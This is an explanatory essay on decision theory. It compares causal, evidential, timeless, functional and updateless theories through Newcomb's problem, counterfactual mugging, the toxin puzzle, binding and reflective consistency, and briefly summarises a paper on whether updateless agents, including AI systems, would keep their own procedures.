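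### Which earlier standpoint?

Even when the agent exists beforehand, there may be several earlier moments at which to measure expected utility. Suppose that in counterfactual mugging, a friend who reads coins correctly 99.5% of the time glimpses the result and tells the agent that it is tails. She now gives heads a probability of 0.5%, so the expected value of paying is 0.005 × $10,000 − 0.995 × $100 = −$49.50.

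| When one measures | Probability of heads | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | 50% | $4,950 |
| After the friend's report | 0.5% | −$49.50 |
| After seeing tails | 0% | −$100 |

Paying is the better policy whenever the probability of heads is above about 0.99%. The first two standpoints both come before the predictor shows her the coin, but they rank the policies differently. So a defender of paying needs a reason to judge the policies from before the toss, not just from before she sees the coin.

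UDT's rule of going back to the agent's prior is definite if a designer has written that prior down. But nobody has a record of what a person would have believed before seeing any evidence, and two people who now agree about everything may have started from different priors. Uncertainty about mathematics raises another difficulty. Suppose the predictor uses the trillionth digit of π instead of a coin, paying out if it is odd and asking for money if it is even. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit may give each possibility a probability of 50%, but the digit could never have been different. Demski acknowledges that "expected utility according to the prior" becomes unclear when an agent is uncertain about such logical facts.

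He suggests a way to choose the standpoint, at least in thought experiments. Anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind a definite procedure for putting agents into it, and we should judge agents by how well they do under the whole procedure. In Bomb, the procedure includes the predictor's simulation and her error rate, so it includes all the cases in which the left box is empty. MacAskill describes only the case in which the agent sees a bomb. But many procedures could put someone in front of a bomb. Outside thought experiments, an agent has to guess which of them she is in, and her guess will depend on her prior.

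Demski thinks a precise measure does exist in a limited setting, single-player games in extensive form. Such a game is a tree of chance events and choices by one player, with a probability for each chance event and a payoff at the end of each branch. One can calculate the average payoff of every complete strategy from the start of the tree. Demski says that UDT chooses the strategy with the highest average, while CDT also requires each later choice to be best at the point when the player makes it. He thinks nobody can state an unfair problem in this setting, because it can't reward a player for the theory she uses. He admits that the setting doesn't yet cover games with several players or uncertainty about logic.

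This gives a clear meaning to the claim that UDT does best, but the claim is true because UDT maximises the same quantity that is being measured. A causalist who accepts every number on the tree can still say that a player should choose what is best from the point she has reached. He can also object to how the tree represents a prediction. For the tree to give the result Demski wants in Bomb, the agent's choice has to occur twice, once in the simulation and once in front of the boxes, with the same strategy governing both. The causalist thinks that an agent standing in front of the boxes controls only the choice she makes there.

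A commenter on Schwarz's post seeks an objective measure by treating thought experiments like software tests. Each problem would be written as a program that takes a strategy and returns a score, and the commenter claims that FDT alone gets the highest score on every such test. Writing the programs would force people to specify details such as how often a blackmailer makes mistakes. But, as Schwarz replies, someone still has to decide what counts as passing. In Parfit's hitchhiker, paying scores higher if the program covers the whole problem, but refusing scores higher if it starts in the city. Schwarz prefers to compare results across a wide range of decision problems, however the agent came to face them. Selfish causal agents generally do better on that test, but he admits he can't prove it is the right one.

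Choosing an earlier standpoint also leaves open which probabilities to use. Schwarz's blog post *A plan you shouldn't follow* describes a player who must choose between two doors. The left door leads to a box containing $7. The right door leads to a black box and a white box, and she may take one of them. A psychologist has put $10 in whichever box he thinks she would take. Suppose she is sure that she will go left, has no idea which box she would otherwise take, and believes the psychologist knows. Calculated causally, the plans "right, then black" and "right, then white" are worth $5 each, because she holds fixed a 50% chance that the money is in each box. The best plan is then to go left for $7. Yet she expects that if she went right, she would take the box with the $10 in it. An evidentialist or an FDT agent would value both plans for going right at $10. Both calculations evaluate the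 plans at the same moment, before the player has chosen a door.

The person doing the measuring may also know something that the agent doesn't. Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, because she will get more of what she wants. MacAskill replies that this depends on what the parent knows. He would hope that his daughter follows EDT or FDT if long-dead predictors have filled the boxes and he can't see inside, but CDT if he has seen the contents and she hasn't. The daughter's problem and beliefs are the same in both cases.

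## Whether the best theory to adopt is the correct theory of choice

A parent who hopes her daughter follows FDT is judging a way of making decisions, but the daughter standing in front of the boxes wants to know what to do. Defenders of TDT and FDT often argue that because these are good theories to follow, their advice must be correct. That argument treats three separate questions as one.

- Which act is it rational for an agent to perform now?
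- Which disposition, or settled tendency to act, would it be best for her to have?
- Which decision procedure would it be best for her to adopt, or for a designer to build into a machine?

### Wanting to be a one-boxer and taking both boxes

Causalists agree that an agent benefits from becoming a one-boxer before the prediction. Suppose a predictor will scan her brain and fill the boxes on Monday, and she will choose on Tuesday. Under CDT, if someone offers her a pill on Sunday that makes people take only one box, she should swallow it, but if she reaches Tuesday without having done so, she should take both boxes.

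A causalist can therefore say "be a one-boxer" and "take both boxes" without contradicting herself, because the two pieces of advice concern different acts with different effects. Taking the pill on Sunday causes the box to be filled, while taking only one box on Tuesday just leaves $1,000 behind.

Philosophers call an irrevocable commitment of this kind "binding". Schwarz points out that an agent who has bound herself makes no decision on Tuesday, because she carries out her plan automatically. He concludes that nobody can rationally decide to one-box, though a rational agent may end up one-boxing.

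Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a theory of rationality can recommend that people stop following it, or even stop believing it, and still be true. In one of his examples, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him thoroughly irrational for a short time. When the robber repeats his threat, the man tells him to go ahead, and the robber sees that threats no longer work. Parfit thinks the man was rational to take the drug but acts irrationally under its influence.

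The example shows that an act can be irrational even though it comes from the best disposition to have, but not that one-boxing is such an act. A one-boxer can say that the drugged man has lost his reason, whereas she has thought about the predictor and reached a conclusion.

### Intending to do what one has no reason to do

Deciding to have a useful disposition may not be enough to acquire it, as Kavka argued in *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983). A billionaire offers an agent $1 million if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check her intention, and if she has it, the money will be in her account by ten the next morning. She doesn't have to drink the toxin to keep the money. The contract forbids tricks such as hiring a hypnotist or paying someone to kill her if she fails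 to drink.

The agent would gladly be ill for a day to earn $1 million. But she knows that by tomorrow afternoon she will either have the money or not, and either way she will have no reason to drink. If she plans to change her mind, she doesn't now intend to drink. Kavka thinks that intentions are dispositions to act, based on reasons for acting, so we can no more intend whatever we like than believe whatever we like. The agent has excellent reasons to intend to drink but no reason to drink. *So why can’t you intend to drink the toxin?* reports wide but not universal agreement among philosophers that ordinary rational agents couldn't form this intention just by deciding to.

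A causal agent who foresees Newcomb's problem but has no pill is in the same position. She can resolve on Sunday to take one box, but she knows she will see good reason on Tuesday to take both. Her resolution is no more sincere than the intention to drink, and a good predictor will notice. A TDT agent avoids this difficulty because she expects to see good reason on Tuesday to take one box.

David Gauthier thought the agent should form the intention and then drink. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he held that a disposition to choose is rational if no other would serve the agent better, and that a choice is rational if it expresses a rational disposition. On this view, if a disposition to one-box is best for the agent, then one-boxing is rational.

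Gauthier's view explains why a rational person keeps her word, and it lets her form useful intentions without being hypnotised. But Gauthier has to explain why the reasons for having a disposition are also reasons for acting on it. Once the money is in the bank, drinking the toxin only brings a day of pain. A follower of Gauthier can say that someone who would reconsider at that point would never have got the money. The causalist agrees, and thinks this is a reason to make oneself unable to reconsider. Mele (1996), in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, criticises both Gauthier's response to the puzzle and a related one by Edward McClennen.

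Gauthier later narrowed his view. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he asked whether carrying out a commitment leaves the agent better off than if she had never made it. Drinking the toxin passes this test, since a day of illness with $1 million is better than neither, but carrying out a threat that has failed to deter anyone does not pass.

The narrower view supports paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, but it gives less support to FDT in other cases. Someone who has seen tails in counterfactual mugging would be $100 better off without her commitment to pay. Someone who receives a blackmail letter despite her commitment to refuse would be $999,000 better off if she had been willing to pay. The view also applies only to people who have made a commitment, so it doesn't cover a player who first hears of the predictor when the boxes are in front of her.

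### The argument from self-modification

Yudkowsky uses the causalist's wish to be a one-boxer as an argument against CDT. One can set it out as follows:

1. A causal agent who expects to face Newcomb's problem, and who can change her decision procedure before the prediction, will change it.
2. An agent who would rather have a different decision procedure is not reflectively consistent.
3. Therefore, followers of CDT are not reflectively consistent.
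4. If a theory's followers are not reflectively consistent, the theory is defective.
5. Therefore, CDT is defective.

Causalists can hardly deny premise 1. An agent who simply wants money will change her decision procedure to get it. Yudkowsky mentions one exception, an agent who values her way of thinking above any prize. He reports, for example, that the writer Isaac Asimov said he would take only the box with the $1,000. Such an agent is reflectively consistent, but only because no reward could compensate her for changing her procedure.

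Only some problems of this kind make a causal agent want to change. As the first section explained, she would bind herself to one-boxing, but not to giving up gum or, in the lesion problem, smoking.

Yudkowsky also gives a case in which evidential agents would like to bind themselves. In "Newcomb's Soda", an experimenter randomly gives half the subjects a soda that makes them want chocolate ice cream and the other half a soda that makes them want vanilla. The subjects can't feel the effect. Those who drank the first soda later receive $1 million, and anyone who eats vanilla ice cream receives $1,000. In the past, 90% of the subjects who chose each flavour had drunk the matching soda.

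An evidential agent choosing her ice cream values chocolate at 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 and vanilla at 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000. Before the sodas are assigned, her plans are no evidence about which soda she will get, so she values a commitment to vanilla at $501,000 and a commitment to chocolate at $500,000. She would therefore commit to vanilla in advance, but choose chocolate if she were still free to choose when the time came.

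| Theory | Newcomb's problem: binds herself to | Newcomb's problem: chooses if free | Soda: binds herself to | Soda: chooses if free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | One box | Both boxes | Vanilla | Vanilla |
| EDT | One box | One box | Vanilla | Chocolate |
| TDT | One box | One box | Vanilla | Vanilla |

TDT's followers choose at the time what they would have committed themselves to in advance. Yudkowsky asked four friends who were new to these problems, a sample he admits is small, and three gave TDT's pair of answers. This suggests that people who one-box needn't be evidentialists, but it doesn't show how people should think, which is the subject of premise 4.

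### What a causal agent would change into

Even if the argument succeeds against CDT, it doesn't follow that a causal agent would adopt TDT. Yudkowsky considers a version of CDT changed only to recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. He adds that the agent might prefer some third procedure to both.

Suppose an agent who follows causal decision theory can change her decision procedure on Sunday. On Tuesday she will face Newcomb's problem with two predictors, one who scanned her brain last Friday and one who will scan it on Monday. Each is right 99% of the time, and the Friday predictor's forecast already allows for any changes she may make on Sunday. Because a change on Sunday can affect Monday's scan but not Friday's, she has reason to adopt a procedure that takes one box from the Monday predictor and both boxes from the Friday predictor. She would prefer this procedure to one that always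 takes one box or one that always takes both.

| Procedure from Sunday onwards | Friday predictor: choice and average return | Monday predictor: choice and average return |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, unchanged | Both boxes, $11,000 | Both boxes, $11,000 |
| The procedure a causal agent would adopt | Both boxes, $11,000 | One box, $990,000 |
| TDT | One box, $990,000 | One box, $990,000 |

People who follow TDT have the highest average return, but the causal agent doesn't choose by average return. Let *p* be her credence on Sunday that the Friday predictor has filled the box. She expects *p* × $1,000,000 from that predictor if she adopts TDT, and $1,000 more if she adopts the mixed procedure, whatever *p* is. So she rejects TDT on Sunday for the same reason that she takes both boxes on Tuesday.

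In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) describes the extreme case, in which the predictor makes the forecast before the agent is born. No commitment she makes can influence the forecast, so she takes both boxes even if she can bind herself. She would also refuse a pill that would turn her into a one-boxer. Premise 1 is therefore true only when the change can still affect the predictor's forecast. It does not support one-boxing in the usual version of Newcomb's problem, in which the agent first learns of the forecast after the predictor has made it. The causal agent may still wish she had always been a one-boxer, as Rachel wished she were like Irene, but she would not choose to become one now.

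The mixed procedure does look arbitrary. It treats two predictors differently only because one scanned the agent before Sunday, and Sunday matters only because she had the chance to change then. A defender of TDT can reasonably say that nobody would design an agent this way from scratch. The causalist will answer that the agent can't influence what happened before that date. Even if Yudkowsky is right that causal agents would imitate timeless ones on "a large class of problems", they may have no reason to become timeless ones.

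### Is reflective consistency a requirement of rationality?

Premise 4 is too strong, as Yudkowsky acknowledges. He imagines a powerful being who will kill a mother's young daughter unless the mother chooses between two boxes by alphabetical order, and who can read her thoughts to check. The mother should rewrite her decision procedure if she can. This doesn't show that her old procedure was flawed, since any sensible procedure would recommend the change. He therefore counts the desire to change against an agent only if the problem is fair, which brings back the dispute about whether payoffs may fairly depend on a prediction. He says causal agents are reflectively consistent on action-determined problems.

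Reflective consistency is also not enough to make someone rational. Yudkowsky jokes that an agent who always picks the alphabetically first option would keep her decision theory, since no theory comes before "alphabetical".

The best reason to treat it as a requirement is that agents who want to constrain their later selves can lose money. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a 33/34 chance of $2,500, but prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Yudkowsky describes a game that exploits these preferences. The game has a 34% chance of reaching a second stage, where a switch determines whether the player gets the certain sum or the gamble. Beforehand, a player with these preferences pays a penny to set the switch to the gamble. If the game reaches the second stage, she pays another penny to set it back, so she has lost two pennies and the switch is where it started.

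A causalist can reply that her own case is different because her preferences never reverse. She always prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000. She wants to bind herself before the prediction only because binding at that point would also make the predictor fill the box.

Yudkowsky presents this reply fairly and then proposes another test. If agents who decide early to take one box end up with exactly as much as agents who decide on the spot, then the timing makes no difference that matters, and paying for an early commitment is a mistake. He admits that this argument is little more than a restatement of the original disagreement. The causalist thinks the timing matters because the early decision caused the good result, while the late one merely accompanied it.

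Losses of this kind can also occur without predictors. Meacham discusses a case by Arntzenius, Elga and John Hawthorne in which Satan offers Eve infinitely many pieces of an apple within two minutes. The first piece is half the apple, the next a quarter, and so on. She values each piece in proportion to its size, and the whole apple is worth 1 unit to her. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10 units. Taking each piece makes her better off, whatever she does with the others, because one piece can't change whether she accepts finitely or infinitely many. So she accepts them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself to stopping after the first 100 pieces, she would have almost the whole apple and stay in Eden.

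Arntzenius and his colleagues conclude that Eve does badly because she can't bind herself, and that CDT and EDT are not at fault. This defence relies on what Meacham calls the Binding Principle, which says that a bad result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. He notes that the principle would help evidentialists more than causalists. An evidentialist who can bind herself in time will get rich in the transparent-box game and bet on the Yankees in the baseball game, but a causalist with the same ability will still be poor if the prediction was made before she existed.

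Meacham rejects the principle. Saying that Eve would be fine if she could bind herself is saying that she would be fine in a different situation, and we wanted to know what she should do in this one. He accepts a weaker principle, on which a bad result doesn't count against a theory if no theory could avoid it without binding. But some theories can avoid it. His cohesive decision theory gives each complete strategy *S* the value

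Σ U₀(*w*) × P₀(*w* if *S*),

added up over the possible worlds *w*, where P₀ and U₀ are the agent's initial probabilities and utilities. She then performs whatever act the best strategy prescribes for her present situation. The theory permits Eve to stop, without any pill or act of will.

Meacham doesn't claim this settles the matter. He says it is a good feature of a theory that people who hold it want to follow it, but that no theory should have this feature in every circumstance. An agent who knows she will forget how a coin landed may reasonably want her later self to bet in a way that her later beliefs won't support. Someone who expects her values to change may not want her later self to act on the new ones. Meacham also gives an example that counts against his own theory, cohesive decision theory. An alcoholic enjoys the company at a bar but believes she will drink if she goes. The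 best strategy is to go and not drink, so the theory recommends going, even though she will probably drink.

Schwarz questions whether one-boxing is even the best disposition to have. In his "Newcomb's Revenge", a demon finds out what the agent would do in Newcomb's problem. She puts $1 million in an opaque box if the agent would take both boxes there, and leaves it empty if the agent would take one. The agent may then take either the opaque box alone or both it and a transparent box containing $1,000. Everyone takes both, so if the demon makes no mistakes, people who would one-box in Newcomb's problem get $1,000 and people who would two-box get $1,001,000.

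Newcomb's Revenge is not a decision-determined problem by Yudkowsky's definition, because the payoff depends on what the agent would do in a problem she may never face. That may be a good reason not to count the result against FDT. But someone choosing a disposition should care about every problem she may meet, including those that are not decision-determined. If the demon is also right 99% of the time, a one-boxing disposition costs an average of $980,000 in Newcomb's Revenge and gains an average of $979,000 in Newcomb's problem. It is therefore worth having only if Newcomb's problem is the more likely of the two.

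A commenter on Schwarz's post thinks people are much more likely to be rewarded for being trustworthy than punished for it, because people constantly judge one another's character when deciding whom to trust. This is plausible in ordinary life, and it is a good practical reason to become trustworthy. A causalist can accept this reason too, since a reputation for honesty causes people to trust her. Another commenter points out that real people already care about integrity and other people, so they may cooperate without FDT.

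### Agents who never want to change

If premise 4 counts against CDT, it also counts against TDT as Yudkowsky presented it in 2010, since a TDT agent who foresees counterfactual mugging would rather be updateless. Updateless agents don't want to change in this way, because they already follow the policy they would have wanted to commit to.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, try to prove that updateless agents would keep their own procedures. They want to know whether AI systems would preserve their safeguards, but they also treat keeping one's own procedure as a condition of rationality, which CDT fails in Newcomb's problem. In their model, a policy assigns an action to every observation. Some actions modify the agent itself, forcing it to respond in a specified way to particular observations. For every policy that includes such actions, another policy produces the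 same outward behaviour without self-modification.

Their fairness assumption is that policies with the same outward behaviour have the same expected utility. A self-modifying policy is therefore exactly as good as one that produces the same behaviour without self-modification. So an agent who follows the version of UDT that chooses whole policies never strictly prefers to modify herself.

Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent chooses all its actions in a single calculation and never has to trust a later self. A realistic agent can't work out every future choice in advance, so they also consider a version of UDT that chooses one action at a time. An agent using this version can fail to coordinate with her later self. Suppose she must press a red or green button twice, and her memory of the first press is erased before the second. She gets $10 if she presses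 green both times, $5 if she presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If, at the second press, she thinks there is an 80% chance that she pressed red before, red has an expected value of 0.8 × $5 = $4 and green has an expected value of 0.2 × $10 = $2. She therefore presses red, although pressing green twice would have been best.

To prove that this agent wouldn't modify herself, they assume that she doesn't face coordination problems of this kind. They concede that this amounts to "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" that she believes her own decisions are good. They offer their results as sketches to develop further.

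The theorems also evaluate everything by the agent's own prior, so an updateless agent with a foolish prior would be just as content with her procedure as one with a sensible prior. They therefore show that UDT can meet the condition that CDT fails, given a fairness assumption, but not that an agent who has seen tails ought to pay.

### Advice for one choice or a design for an agent

CDT could be the correct account of which act is best at a given point, and UDT the correct account of which policy is best overall. This might resolve the dispute, because the two theories would then be about different questions.

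A defender of UDT can object that this takes too narrow a view of a decision problem. An adviser who considers only the agent's beliefs, desires and options at a single decision point can't tell whether the agent could ever have got there. For example, the statistics in the smoking lesion problem can't be true of a population of CDT agents, who would all smoke, or of a population of EDT agents, who would all refrain. To discover this, one has to specify a procedure, put people who follow it into the situation, and work out what happens.

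This broader view fits Demski's earlier proposal to judge agents by how they do under the whole process that puts them into a problem. By this standard, a procedure does well if its followers get good results on average, provided that the beliefs we give them match what actually happens to people who follow it. UDT then does better than its rivals in counterfactual mugging and the transparent-box game.

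The defender can add that a person is more than a series of separate choosers, because her choices normally serve purposes she keeps over time. It seems wrong for a theory to recommend on Sunday that she obstruct the choice it will recommend on Tuesday. This is the best case for treating reflective consistency as a requirement, because it doesn't rest on who ends up richer. It applies well to the causal agent who would pay to stop herself from taking both boxes.

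The argument is less convincing when applied to someone who has seen tails. If she has always cared only about how things go in the actual world, she can refuse to pay without betraying any purpose she had before the toss, because she has merely learned which world is actual. The broader view also depends on a prior that the single decision point doesn't supply, and it is unclear what an actual person's prior is, as the previous section explained.

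A designer who builds a machine before a predictor examines it can cause the predictor to expect one-boxing. A causalist and a defender of FDT will therefore both build a machine that takes one box from such a predictor. They will still disagree about how the machine should respond to a predictor who made her forecast before the designer began work, and about what the machine would have reason to do if it could reconsider once the boxes were in front of it.
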